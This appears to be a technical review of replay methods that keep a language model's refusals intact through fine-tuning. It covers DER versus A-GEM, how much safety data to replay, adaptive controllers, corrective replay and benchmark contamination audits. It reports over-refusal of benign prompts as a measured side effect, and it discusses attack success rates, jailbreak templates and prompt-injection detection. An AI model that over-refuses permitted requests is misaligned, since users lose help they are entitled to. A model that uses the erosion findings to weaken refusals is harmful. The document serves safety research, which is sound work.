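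Alssum and colleagues conclude that DER offers the best balance, but in this table A-GEM had nearly the same ASR and scored slightly better on all three tasks. They also report that both methods lost less than two points in task performance, although DER's score in mathematics fell by 2.8 and A-GEM's by 2.2. With 500 test problems, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

The stronger evidence for DER is that it preserved refusals better than A-GEM when the training data contained some harmful examples. The benign comparison didn't include plain ER, so the study can't show whether stored logits worked better than stored answers.

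DER also worked on two other models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, which Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics.

| Model | Task only: ASR | Task only: score | DER: ASR | DER: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 83.7 | 49.8 | 7.1 | 48.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 78.8 | 30.4 | 4.0 | 32.6 |

The paper does not say whether the training data in these runs contained harmful examples. The high rates for task-only training suggest that the data might have.

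The main drawback of DER was over-refusal. With DER, Llama 2 refused 14.4% of benign prompts after learning mathematics, 8.9% after film reviews and 16.1% after code, averaged over XSTest and two sets from OR-Bench. After task-only training, it refused between 0.9% and 1.3%. The ASR figures reported beside these rates match those from the runs with harmful examples in the data, so over-refusal may have been different after purely benign fine-tuning.

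LwF refused at most 3.0% of the benign prompts in the same comparison. Alssum and colleagues suggest that DER refused more because it trains on additional safety data. They mention only unsafe prompts with refusals when they describe the DER replay set, and such a set would not train the model to answer borderline benign prompts.

### The importance of the teacher

DER left an ASR of 0.5% to 0.7% on Llama 2 after benign fine-tuning in Alssum and colleagues' study, but 46.7% on Mistral in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's. The difference makes sense given the teachers, the models that supplied the stored logits. Alssum and colleagues used a model that they had just trained to refuse harmful requests, so staying close to it kept the fine-tuned model safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a publicly released Mistral that already answered 52.1% of the harmful requests. Their safer teachers gave results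 much closer to the other study's, with an ASR of 4.9% for Llama 3 and 2.1% for Gemma.

Both studies used a version of Mistral 7B, which makes the contrast clearer. When Alssum and colleagues used a teacher they had aligned themselves, the ASR after DER was 7.1%. The studies used different harmful prompts, judges and new tasks, so the size of the gap between 7.1% and 46.7% means little, but its direction is what we would expect from the DER loss.

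The over-refusal figures are harder to compare. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the original models and found that DER raised Mistral's over-refusal only modestly, from 13.0% to 18.1% on OR-Bench-hard. Alssum and colleagues give no over-refusal rate for their aligned Llama 2, so the 8.9% to 16.1% they measured after DER could be a side effect of replay, or over-refusal that the model had already learned from its 10,000 safety examples and that DER preserved.

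A developer should measure the teacher's ASR and over-refusal rate before choosing a loss. If both are acceptable, DER is the natural choice because it changes them least. If the ASR is too high, DER will keep it high. The developer could then use ER or DER++ and watch for over-refusal, or first give the model more safety training and then store its logits, as Alssum and colleagues did. The second route lets the developer check and correct the improved model before task training starts. Neither study compared the two routes on the same model.

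## How much to replay and when

After choosing a loss, a developer must also decide how much data to replay and when during training. Published replay amounts are hard to compare because papers count them differently.

### Counting replay

Three quantities describe the amount of replay:

- the replay fraction, which is the share of training examples that come from the replay set
- the number of distinct examples in the replay set
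- the number of repetitions, or how often the model trains on each one

If a developer adds 500 replay examples to 5,000 task examples and trains for three epochs, the replay fraction is 500/5,500, or 9.1%, and the model sees each replay example three times. Showing 150 replay examples ten times each would give the same 1,500 presentations and the same fraction, but the smaller set would cover fewer kinds of harm, and the model would be more likely to memorise the examples' wording.

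The fraction also determines how strongly replay counts in the loss. If the program averages over all examples, a replay fraction r gives

L = (1 − r) L_task + r L_replay

so replay has r/(1 − r) times the weight of the task:

| Replay fraction r | Relative weight r/(1 − r) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 9.1% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

The weight grows faster than the fraction, so moving from 9.1% to 30% makes replay count more than four times as much.

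Many training programs average the loss over tokens rather than examples, so refusals, which are often short, get less weight. If the 500 replayed answers have 40 tokens each and the 5,000 task answers have 200 each, replay makes up 9.1% of the examples but only 20,000 of the 1,020,000 tokens, or about 2% of the weight in the loss.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses one number to determine which candidates join the safety set and a separate number to determine how strongly that set influences the final training.

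### The 2023 dose experiment

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of how many safety examples a model needs. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, turned them into instructions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses, most of which were refusals. They then added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained LoRA adapters for four epochs on LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

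When LLaMA 7B was fine-tuned without safety examples, 44 of its first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Average harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the training data. Bianchi and colleagues judged 500 to 1,000 examples, or 2.4% to 4.8%, enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed, however many safety examples were added.

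Adding safety examples also caused over-refusal. With 2,000 of them, 9.1% of the data, the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

The wording of the examples mattered as well as their number. When Bianchi and colleagues trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"), the model complied with harmful instructions more often.

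All three models were base models with few refusals to lose, so the experiment measured how many examples it takes to teach refusals. Preserving existing refusals could take fewer examples, or more if training on the new task strongly discourages refusing.

Later work has confirmed that a small number of safety examples can reduce harm considerably. Pham and colleagues used 150 random examples from the same safety data, which lowered the average harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.48.

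Researchers no longer assume that replaying more data is always safer. In Qi and colleagues' trial on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,000 examples worked no better than 250. In *GR-SAP*, a replay fraction of 0.1 was enough, and larger fractions were often worse.

Over-refusal also depends on the other data in the fine-tuning mix. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, adding jailbreak-like benign prompts also reduced refusals of plain benign prompts, from 32–36% to 14–17% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

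*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) tested different shares of general data in the safety training of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. An earlier version refused too often after its developers added many more refusals to the training data but no more general data, which cut the general share from about 49% to 10.6%. The developers then trained six models with general shares from 10% to 60%, using the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples in each.

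Over-refusal was 9.2% at both the lowest and highest general shares and ranged from 5.4% to 21.2% in between, rather than falling steadily as the share rose. The test had 184 prompts and one training run per share, so some of this variation may be chance. Even so, a developer cannot safely estimate over-refusal at one share from results at two others.

### When to replay

The simplest schedule is constant mixing, which keeps the replay fraction the same throughout training. Nearly all the safety experiments described so far used it. A developer can also replay in separate phases between tasks, let a trained controller adjust the mixture, or replay only when a measurement shows that the model has drifted.

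Alternatives to constant mixing exist because forgetting is uneven, so a constant fraction may waste training on behaviour that is already stable. For refusals, though, constant mixing has the clear advantage of starting at the first step. In Qi and colleagues' SAMSum experiment, most of the rise in the attack success rate (ASR) came within the first ten gradient steps. A schedule that waits for evidence of damage would start after most of it had happened, and would have to restore refusals instead of preserving them.

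### A controller trained on a small model

Shihab, Afrin and Sharma (2026), in *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing*, trained a small neural network to choose the mixture while a language model learns a series of tasks. Every 50 gradient steps, this controller receives:

- the model's loss on a validation set for each task so far, rescaled so that models of different sizes are comparable
- the change in each loss since the previous check
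- the current task and how far through it the training is

It then assigns each task a share of the next batches. Future tasks are hidden from it.

The controller learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that can be written as

reward = fall in current loss − λ × average rise in earlier losses + κ × safety score

where λ and κ are constants. Learning takes 200 episodes, each a complete run through the sequence of tasks. To make this affordable, Shihab and colleagues ran the episodes on Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, and then used the finished controller on Llama 3 8B without further training.

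This can work only if small and large models tend to forget the same tasks. Shihab and colleagues ranked tasks by forgetting in both sizes, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.90 between Pythia-410M and a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They put the total cost at 2.4 ordinary training runs of the large model, against 121 for training the controller on the large model directly. (Their own cost formula would give about 201 for 200 episodes, so the ratio of fifty is only rough.)

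The safety score subtracts a penalty for over-refusal, so that a model cannot score well by refusing everything:

S = refusal accuracy on harmful prompts − γ × over-refusal rate on benign prompts

One of the five task sequences begins with safety training and continues with code, writing and mathematics. This is close to situation (a), in which a model learns ordinary tasks and should keep its refusals. After the whole sequence, the results were:

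| Replay method | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Benign prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10% | 58.7 | 89.1 |
| Fixed 30% | 67.3 | 86.4 |
| InsCL, which weights earlier tasks by similarity | 74.8 | 87.2 |
| Controller trained on the small model | 81.2 | 88.3 |
| Controller trained on the large model | 82.5 | 88.1 |

The controller preserved more refusals than either fixed fraction, and over-refusal stayed close to that of the 10% run. It replayed the most safety data just after safety training, less while the model trained on code, and more again while it trained on writing, when refusals began to weaken.

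The fixed baselines are weaker than they look because they draw evenly from all earlier tasks. By the mathematics stage there were three earlier tasks, so safety examples made up only about 3.3% of the data in the 10% run. A fairer test of timing held the mixture constant at the controller's average, and the safety score over all five sequences fell from 85.8 to 79.0. When Shihab and colleagues instead removed the safety term from the reward, the score fell to 78.4, so a controller that only tries to limit general forgetting cannot be relied on to protect refusals.

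Shihab and colleagues report a score of 85.3 for the safety sequence, but the score is refusal accuracy minus a penalty, so it cannot exceed the refusal accuracy of 81.2%. They also give no value for γ. With γ = 1, the score would be 81.2 − 11.7 = 69.5. The two separate rates in the table are therefore more useful than the score.

The controller did less well on sequences with medical and legal tasks because the small model had too little knowledge of those fields for its losses to be informative. Noisy validation data raised average forgetting from 8.6 to 11.2 points. The controller also protects only what its validation set measures, so it would not detect forgetting on an attack style missing from that set.

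### Replay after a failed safety check

A simpler approach is to test the model after each task and replay earlier data only if it fails. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did this in *SafeAnchor* while training Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on medicine, law and code, which is another case of situation (a).

After each task, they measure the refusal rate sₜ on 200 harmful prompts and compare it with the original rate s₀. Corrective replay starts if

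sₜ < (1 − τ) s₀

With s₀ = 91.4% and a tolerance τ of 0.05, the threshold is 86.8%. If the model falls below it, the model trains for 200 steps on a mixture of current task data and 500 safety examples, which include benign prompts with helpful answers. If it fails again, it gets at most one more block of 200 steps.

In 15 checks on Llama (three tasks, five random seeds), the rate fell below the threshold three times. One block was enough each time and raised the rate from 86.2% to 88.9% on average. Guo and colleagues also varied the length of the block on the two runs that had failed after the code task:

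| Corrective steps | Refusal rate afterwards (%) | Change in task performance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 88.0 | −0.2 |
| 200 | 88.9 | −0.3 |
| 400 | 89.1 | −0.7 |
| 800 | 89.2 | −1.4 |

Corrective replay provided a small part of the method's protection. Most came from projection, which removes the part of each task update that lies in the weight directions most important to the safety examples. The overall safety score in the table averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from social bias.

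| Training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety score after three tasks |
|---|---|
| Tasks only | 43.6 |
| Tasks with 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 |
| Projection | 82.4 |
| Projection and a penalty for changed outputs on safety prompts | 83.7 |
| All of these, with monitoring and corrective replay | 85.2 |

Monitoring and corrective replay added 1.5 points, not much more than the usual variation between seeds. The penalty is a form of constant replay, since throughout training it compares the model's outputs on safety prompts with those of the previous version.

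A share of safety data that looks adequate after one task may not be adequate after several. In the row for 10% mixing, the score fell from 91.4 for the original model to 82.5 after one task, 64.8 after three and 50.9 after five. However, the added data came from BeaverTails, which had also done badly as a replay set in *GR-SAP*, and better examples might have slowed the decline.

Guo and colleagues report 91.4 as both the original refusal rate and the original overall score, so one of the two may be wrong. They did not test over-refusal, and they took the monitoring prompts and some of the final test prompts from HarmBench.

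A single threshold can also miss a loss of refusals concentrated in one category. At 91.4%, the model refuses about 183 of the 200 prompts, and it can lose nine of those refusals without triggering replay. If all nine were for malware prompts, the model might have stopped refusing malware requests entirely. Separate thresholds for each category would catch this but would require more prompts.

### Reducing the cost of replay

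Replay takes up training steps, and a developer may need several runs to find a good fraction of replayed data. Two studies offer ways to reduce this extra training, but they measure general forgetting and don't test refusals.

*Replay on Demand*, the method of Thede and colleagues for further pretraining, removes the need to choose a fraction. New and old examples compete for places in each batch according to two scores:

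score of a new example = current loss − loss of a model specialised in the new domain

score of an old example = current loss − loss of the original model

At each step, the method scores twice as many examples as it needs and trains on the higher-scoring half. A new example scores highly if the model still has much to learn from it, and an old example scores highly if the model has forgotten it.

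The replay fraction starts near zero, because the model has not yet forgotten anything, and reaches 19% to 32% near the end of training. The average over all of training was 16% to 24% in the runs for which Thede and colleagues report it.

On legal text with a 12-billion-parameter model, they report 43% less forgetting than with fixed 10% replay, and the model learned the new domain equally well. But their method replayed earlier data 21% of the time in that run. Compared with fixed 20% replay, forgetting was only about 13% lower (0.071 against 0.082), and the model learned the new domain slightly better. So the main benefit is avoiding the search for a good replay fraction.

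The method also needs a specialised model and has to score every candidate, but a small model can do this work for a larger one. When Thede and colleagues recorded the batches chosen for a 4-billion-parameter model and used them to train a 35-billion-parameter model, the larger model forgot roughly as little as it did with fixed 32% replay.

Applying this to refusals could be risky, because the scores average the loss over all tokens. Suppose a stored refusal has 50 tokens, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of its first token from 99% to 50%. The average loss rises by only

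ln(0.99/0.50)/50 ≈ 0.014

so the example would get a low score even though half of the model's responses would now open differently. Scoring only the first few tokens might work better, since harmless fine-tuning affects refusals mainly there.

In *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay*, Hickok (2025) used less replay overall by moving part of it to the end of each task. The model trains on the new task with little replay, then trains only on old examples in a consolidation phase. Hickok tested this on image classifiers that learned 20 tasks in a row.

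Hickok's baseline replays one old image for every new one, which he calls a replay ratio of 1.0 (a replay fraction of 50%). For every 1,000 new images, one of his reduced schedules replays 250 old images during the task and about 200 afterwards, 55% fewer than the baseline. Its final accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 73.8% for the baseline and 72.6% for a schedule that spread the same reduced amount evenly through training. When Hickok also averaged the weights from before and after each task, the model matched the baseline with 65% fewer replayed images.

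For refusals, a consolidation phase would resemble Guo and colleagues' corrective replay, but without the test that triggers it. Ung and colleagues nearly restored lost accuracy with a small amount of the original safety data, which suggests that such a phase could work. But ending on refusals alone might make the model refuse too often, so the phase should probably include borderline benign prompts and some task data.

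### Choosing a starting dose

For an aligned model learning an ordinary task, a reasonable starting point is constant replay at 5% to 10% of examples, with several hundred distinct prompts covering the categories of harm. That range includes the fraction that was enough in *GR-SAP* and the 5% that Alssum and colleagues used successfully. The developer could then try half and double the starting amount, and keep the smallest amount that gives an acceptable attack success rate and over-refusal rate.

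The replay fraction has to be tuned because similar fractions have had very different effects. A fraction of about 10% protected refusals well in *GR-SAP*, but safety still declined steadily over Guo and colleagues' chain of tasks, and the same fraction caused severe over-refusal when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral on stored answers. The quality of the examples, the loss and the number of tasks can all change the result.

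The amount of replay needed also depends on the starting model and the learning rate. Before any fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 65.5% for Mistral on one set of harmful prompts, against 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5. Raising the learning rate tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002, made all three models lose much more of their safety on most tasks. It also tended to improve task accuracy, so developers have a reason to use the higher rate and may then need more replay.

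No study has established how much to replay in situation (b), where the new data teach a narrow safety policy. The replay fraction is less informative there because the new data also contain refusals. Suppose the replay set has 350 refusals and 150 answers to benign prompts. If it is mixed with 5,000 ordinary task examples, refusals make up 350 of the 5,500 examples, or 6.4%. If it is mixed with 5,000 examples of a new policy, half of them refusals, the total is 2,850 refusals out of 5,500, or 52%. The replay fraction is 9.1% in both cases, but the second mixture is much more likely to cause over-refusal, and the developer would probably need to replay a larger share of benign prompts.

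## Keeping evaluation prompts out of the replay set

To compare replay fractions, a developer needs test prompts that the model has never trained on, and replay makes these harder to find. Unlike a set of conversation summaries, a safety replay set consists largely of harmful requests, such as requests for bomb recipes, and these often come from the same public collections that supply the safety benchmarks. If a test prompt is also in the replay set, the model may refuse it from memory, so a low attack success rate (ASR) is weak evidence that it still refuses new requests.

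Researchers call it contamination when test prompts appear in the training data. Decontamination means removing every training example that matches or closely resembles a test prompt. Most of the audits described here come from work on topics other than replay, and none covers situation (b), in which the model learns a new safety policy.

### A benchmark with a 20% overlap

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six copies of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion parameters on 500 million tokens each. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. They then gave all six the same instruction training, which included refusals, and the same DPO training on general preference data. They measured how much of its refusal rate each copy lost during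 DPO.

Some of the safety text came from BeaverTails, which also supplied one of the three sets of harmful test prompts. Lu and colleagues therefore checked all three for overlap:

| Test | Prompts | Also in the safety text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 1,000 | 196 | 19.6% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 2 | 0.4% |
| XSTest (harmful prompts) | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |

Of the 196 BeaverTails prompts, 185 were exact matches. Lu and colleagues removed the overlapping prompts from the tests and reported their main comparison on the rest. The copy trained on web text lost 32.2 points of refusal on average and the copy trained on safety text lost 24.0, so the 8.2-point benefit does not depend on the overlapping prompts. The benefit also appeared on AdvBench (3.3 points) and XSTest (16.2 points), which had hardly any overlap.

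Elsewhere in the paper, Lu and colleagues report an average benefit of 9.1 points on the unfiltered prompts. The difference of 0.9 points is about as large as the usual variation between training runs, and they do not attribute it to contamination. But a replay set could have a stronger effect than their safety text, because it pairs each prompt with a refusal and the model may see the pair many times, as it did in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment.

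### How much overlap can change a score

Suppose a share c of the test prompts is in the replay set. If the model refuses those at a rate m and new prompts at a rate g, then

measured refusal rate = c·m + (1 − c)·g

Take the BeaverTails overlap of 19.6%, and imagine a model that refuses all of the overlapping prompts and 80% of the others. The measured rate is

0.196 × 100% + 0.804 × 80% = 83.9%

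If a model trained without replay refuses 80% of all the prompts, replay appears to raise the refusal rate by 3.9 percentage points, although it has not changed how the model responds to new requests.

The inflation equals c(m − g), so it is largest for models that refuse new prompts least often. If the model refused only 50% of new prompts, the measured rate would be 59.8%, almost ten points too high. Contamination can therefore make the gap between a poor replay method and a good one look smaller than it is.

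Test prompts in the replay set can also distort experiments on the amount of replay. If 2% of the examples in a public collection are test prompts, a random sample of 100 contains about two of them and a sample of 1,000 contains about twenty. The measured attack success rate (ASR) could therefore fall as the replay set grows, even if the model gets no better at refusing new requests.

Sometimes a simple calculation can rule out known overlap as the explanation for a good result. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. It missed only 4 of 4,417 Russian prompt-injection attacks, which are attempts to override a system's instructions. At least 27.1% of these attacks overlapped with its training data. Even if all four misses were among the other 3,220 or so, the classifier caught more than 99.8% of those. But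 the 27.1% is a minimum, and the search could have missed further overlap.

The effect of overlap between the replay set and the evaluation prompts depends on the replayed answers, so overlap does not always improve a safety score. In *GR-SAP*, BeaverTails did badly as a replay set even though one of the tests came from it.

### Freezing the tests and matching the text

The developer should choose every test, including those for over-refusal, before building the replay set, and then leave them unchanged. Saving a hash of each test file, a short code that changes if the file does, makes later edits easy to detect. The starting model may already have seen a benchmark during pretraining or its original safety training, which freezing the tests cannot undo. Every fine-tuned copy shares that exposure, so it probably distorts comparisons between copies less than each copy's measured refusal rate.

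The next step is to normalise the text and look for exact matches. The audit in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) converts text to lower case, removes punctuation, collapses repeated spaces and compares hashes of the results. This is fast and produces almost no false alarms, but it misses a match if even one word has changed.

Most audits look for partial copies by searching for n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words or tokens) that appear in both texts. *Tmax* (2026) uses 13-token sequences because longer sequences produce fewer accidental matches. *SRPO* (2026) used 8-token sequences and found three matches between its training data and a mathematics benchmark, all of them common phrases such as "find the value of x such that".

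This method works poorly on many safety prompts because they are short. The test prompt "How do I break into a house?" has only seven words, so no 8-word sequence can match it, even if the replay set contains an exact copy. The table shows how three searches would probably treat five replay prompts. The search in the last column compares embeddings, as the duplicate filter in *GR-SAP* does.

| Replay prompt | Exact match after normalising | Shared 8-word sequence | Similar embedding |
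|---|---|---|---|
| "how do i break into a house" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house" | No | No | Probably |
| A long story about a heist that ends with the test question | No | No | Perhaps not |
| The test question in German | No | No | Only with a multilingual model |
| "How do I break into a car?" | No | No | Probably, though the request is different |

Shorter sequences would catch more copies but also more stock phrases. For example, "Write a step-by-step guide on how to" has nine words if "step-by-step" counts as three, and it could introduce almost any harmful request.

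Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, remove a training prompt if it exactly matches a test prompt after normalisation. They also remove it if the two share enough n-grams and a specific detail, such as a quoted title or a named person, so that stock phrases alone don't trigger removal. These rules removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. They avoided comparing single words because long writing prompts share so much general vocabulary. For safety prompts, the specific detail could be the name of a drug, weapon or piece of software.

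The way an audit scores overlap matters too. *AssetForge* (2026) includes a Jaccard similarity test among its five checks:

Jaccard similarity = sequences that appear in both texts ÷ distinct sequences that appear in either

The overlap check flags pairs that score at least 0.12 on 5-token sequences. Suppose a 12-word test request appears word for word inside a 162-word jailbreak in the replay set. Counting words as tokens, the request has 8 five-word sequences and the jailbreak has 158, so the score is 8/158, or about 0.05, and this check alone would miss the match. Dividing the 8 shared sequences by the number in the test request instead would give 8/8, or 100%.

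Tulu 3, a 2024 open recipe for training assistants, counts a test example as overlapping if more than half of its tokens belong to 8-token sequences that it shares with a single training example. Its developers excluded training sets that overlapped with more than 2% of an evaluation. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, 2026) cites this rule in its own audit.

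A 2% limit applied to Lu and colleagues' counts would exclude the whole safety text because of its overlap with BeaverTails, but would allow the 1.5% overlap with XSTest. Such a limit may be sensible for a large training mixture with many sources to choose from. For a replay set of a few hundred prompts, removing every match and keeping the rest makes more sense.

### Searching for paraphrases and reviewing matches

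An embedding search can find paraphrases that share few words with the test prompt. The audit in *AssetForge* compares each of 6,000 training examples with each of 600 test tasks, or 3.6 million pairs for one training file. A replay set of 500 prompts and a test set of 1,000 would produce only 500,000 pairs, so a developer can score all of them and read the closest few hundred.

No similarity threshold cleanly separates paraphrases of evaluation prompts from other prompts on the same subject. Tulu 3's developers tried using embeddings and found the two hard to tell apart. A developer could score some known paraphrases and some pairs that are merely related, use those scores to set a provisional threshold, and then review every pair that falls near it.

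This review is particularly important for safety prompts because a harmful prompt and a harmless one can have similar embeddings. A question about killing a computer process, for example, may have an embedding close to that of a question about killing a person. The reviewer should check whether the two prompts ask for the same thing and should get the same answer. If they do, the reviewer should remove the replay prompt. If one is harmful and the other harmless, they are not duplicates, and automatically removing replay prompts in such cases could eliminate the contrasts that limit over-refusal.

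Overlap checks can also miss translated prompts. Oblakov and colleagues searched for overlap only within each language, but their English and Russian attack tests are translations of the same 4,417 items. They warn that the low overlap for the English version therefore does not show that it was independent of the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its check in English because its training data included the English originals of translated questions, and found no matches there.

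When a replay prompt matches a test prompt, the developer should also remove other versions of the same request. Suppose the replay set contains a burglary question, a paraphrase of it and two jailbreaks built around it. If the developer removes only the paraphrase, the model could still memorise the answer from the other three. One way to find all the versions is to link every pair of prompts above a similarity threshold, then remove every replay prompt connected to a test prompt, directly or through other prompts. If the threshold is too low, prompts about burgling houses could link to prompts about cars and then banks, and the developer would remove every burglary prompt. If the dataset records which original request each prompt came from, using those records is more reliable.

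### Reporting the counts and repeating the test

For every test set, a developer should report the search thresholds and how many prompts each search found and removed. *AssetForge* also records hashes of its training files and audit reports so that others can confirm they are checking the same data.

The share of training data that overlaps with a benchmark can be misleading. In the worst mixture in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), 0.057% of documents were flagged for sharing a 10-word sequence with a benchmark. The paper calls this negligible, but it amounts to 5,991 documents, and many benchmarks have only a few hundred items. The share of test prompts with a match matters more because it is the c in the formula for the measured rate.

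A dataset labeled "clean" can still contain test prompts. The audit in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* returns "clean" if fewer than 5% of items match exactly and fewer than 10% match approximately. Under such a rule, a replay set of 500 prompts could pass with 24 exact copies of test prompts.

If the developer discovers the overlap before training, removing the replay prompts leaves the full test usable. If training has already finished, the developer can remove the affected test prompts and recalculate every score, as Lu and colleagues did. The smaller test is somewhat less precise, and it may also be easier or harder than the full one. Including a model trained without replay helps to separate such differences from memorisation:

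effect of memorisation = gain from replay on overlapping prompts − gain from replay on clean prompts

Suppose replay raises the refusal rate from 85% to 100% on overlapping prompts and from 75% to 80% on clean ones. Memorisation may then account for about 10 of the 15 points gained on the overlapping prompts, since the clean prompts gained 5. This is only an estimate, because replay might have helped more on the overlapping prompts for other reasons.

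### Measured effects of removing the overlap

Decontamination affects some results more than others. In *SRPO*, removing the three flagged problems changed the mathematics score from 81.2 to 81.0, as expected when the matches are only common phrases. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that the benefit of a method for selecting training text fell from 4.13 to 3.40 points after the researchers removed overlapping test items. As a separate check, they also removed overlap from the training data.

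The largest effect was in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. Of the 450 items in a logic test, 175 (38.9%) shared a 13-word sequence with the training data. The test and part of the training data came from the same pool, which the researchers had not checked because they assumed it was used only for evaluation. Removing the shared items changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the model. Because the changes were so uneven, the overlap could have altered the models' ranking as well as their scores.

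None of these three results concerns refusals or supports a prediction about replay. Lu and colleagues' figures of 9.1 and 8.2 points are closer to the subject, but they did not design their study to measure the effect of contamination.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) suggests how such an experiment might work. The researchers continued training a small language model on web text mixed with items from a question-answering benchmark. In the main condition, they planted 200 items and kept another 200 out. They compared planting exact copies, paraphrases, copies with shuffled words, and only the answers, and they included each planted item four times.

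A researcher could put a random half of a refusal benchmark into the replay set and test the model on both halves. Any difference beyond chance would show how much the model gains from training on the exact prompts. Repeating the experiment with paraphrased prompts in the replay set would show whether removing only exact copies is enough.

### Leaks outside the harmful prompts

Benign replay prompts need the same overlap checks as harmful ones, because an audit of harmful prompts alone can miss overlap with the over-refusal tests. A developer who needs borderline benign prompts may well take them from XSTest or OR-Bench, which are also common tests of over-refusal. If the replay set pairs those prompts with helpful answers, the measured over-refusal rate falls because the model was trained on the test prompts. If harmful test prompts also leak into the replay set, a model could score well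 on both ASR and over-refusal and still respond badly to new prompts.

Replay prompts written by a model aren't necessarily new, because the model may have seen a benchmark during training and may reproduce parts of it. This is a particular concern with methods like *GR-SAP*, which asks the model to repeat a request that it supposedly refused in the past. The low overlap in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* is only mildly reassuring, because the models in that study rephrased web pages they were given. A model that writes harmful requests from memory might copy more. The solution is to run the full audit on generated prompts after the last filtering or rewriting step.

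Jailbreak templates create a different problem. The replay set might contain a role-playing story wrapped around a request for malware, while the test uses the same story with a request for drugs. The requests are different, but the model may have learned to refuse the story. A developer can compare the templates and the underlying requests separately, then test four combinations:

| | Template in the replay set | New template |
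|---|---|---|
| **Request in the replay set** | Memory of both | Recognises the request in a new disguise |
| **New request** | May recognise only the template | Refuses something new in both respects |

The bottom-right cell is the best evidence that refusals will carry over to new attacks. Wrapping the replayed templates around harmless requests would show whether the model has just learned to refuse anything in that style.

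### Separate prompts for tuning

Choosing the replay fraction by its score on the final test also leaks information, even if no test prompt enters the training data. Suppose five fractions all have a true ASR of 10%, and each measurement varies independently by about 2 points by chance. The lowest of the five measurements will average about 7.7%, so reporting it would make the chosen fraction look better than it is.

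The remedy is to choose the fraction, loss and number of epochs on a development set, then use the final test once. Three of Oblakov and colleagues' internal test sets influenced decisions during development, but they used a fourth, with 156 requests and 156 responses, only after the classifier was final. Every request in that set was an attack, so it could not measure false alarms on harmless requests. A final test for replay should therefore include borderline benign prompts.

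Methods that monitor safety during training also need a separate set of prompts. In *SafeAnchor*, both the monitoring prompts and some of the final test prompts came from HarmBench. Even if the two sets shared no prompts, the method had extra opportunities to make corrections using requests similar to those in the final test.

### Separate judges for filtering and scoring

The system that grades the answers can also cause leakage, even after duplicate prompts are removed. In *GR-SAP*, WildGuard both checked the replayed answers and scored the fine-tuned models. If WildGuard wrongly accepts a certain kind of harmful answer, such answers can enter the replay set, and a model that learns to imitate them will still score well.

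Scoring at least a sample with a second judge would reveal some of these errors. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) used GPT-4o to decide whether answers were harmful, then had a person, Claude and Gemini assess a sample of 400. GPT-4o agreed with the person on 86.0% of the answers, with Claude on 92.1% of those it could compare and with Gemini on 89.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models they tested, agreement with Claude was much lower, at 79.6%. High overall agreement may therefore hide lower agreement on the model a developer is studying.

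Simple refusal detectors have a similar weakness. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters. Experience replay trains the model to use the wording in the replay set, so it could raise this count even if the model opened with such a phrase and then helped anyway. When Lu and colleagues repeated their comparison with WildGuard, the benefit of safety text on five test sets was 8.2 points instead of 9.3. Their conclusion held, but this kind of check would matter more for a replay set that repeats a few stock refusals.

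### Splitting a benchmark by behaviour

Nawal and colleagues split their training and test prompts before training. They wanted to know whether teaching a model to refuse in words would also stop it from calling a web-retrieval tool for a harmful request. Each HarmBench "behaviour" describes one harmful task. The researchers trained on 80 behaviours from the benchmark's validation set and tested on 296 others. They paired the training behaviours with eight short refusals in rotation and added 80 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

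On the 296 new behaviours, training reduced the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call by 19.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 54.8 for Hermes 3 and 61.5 for Mistral Nemo 12B. These three models still called the tool for 94.9% to 99.0% of benign requests. The other four results are harder to interpret because two models stopped calling the tool for benign requests, one began repeating tool-call tokens, and one called the tool for only 80.7% of benign requests.

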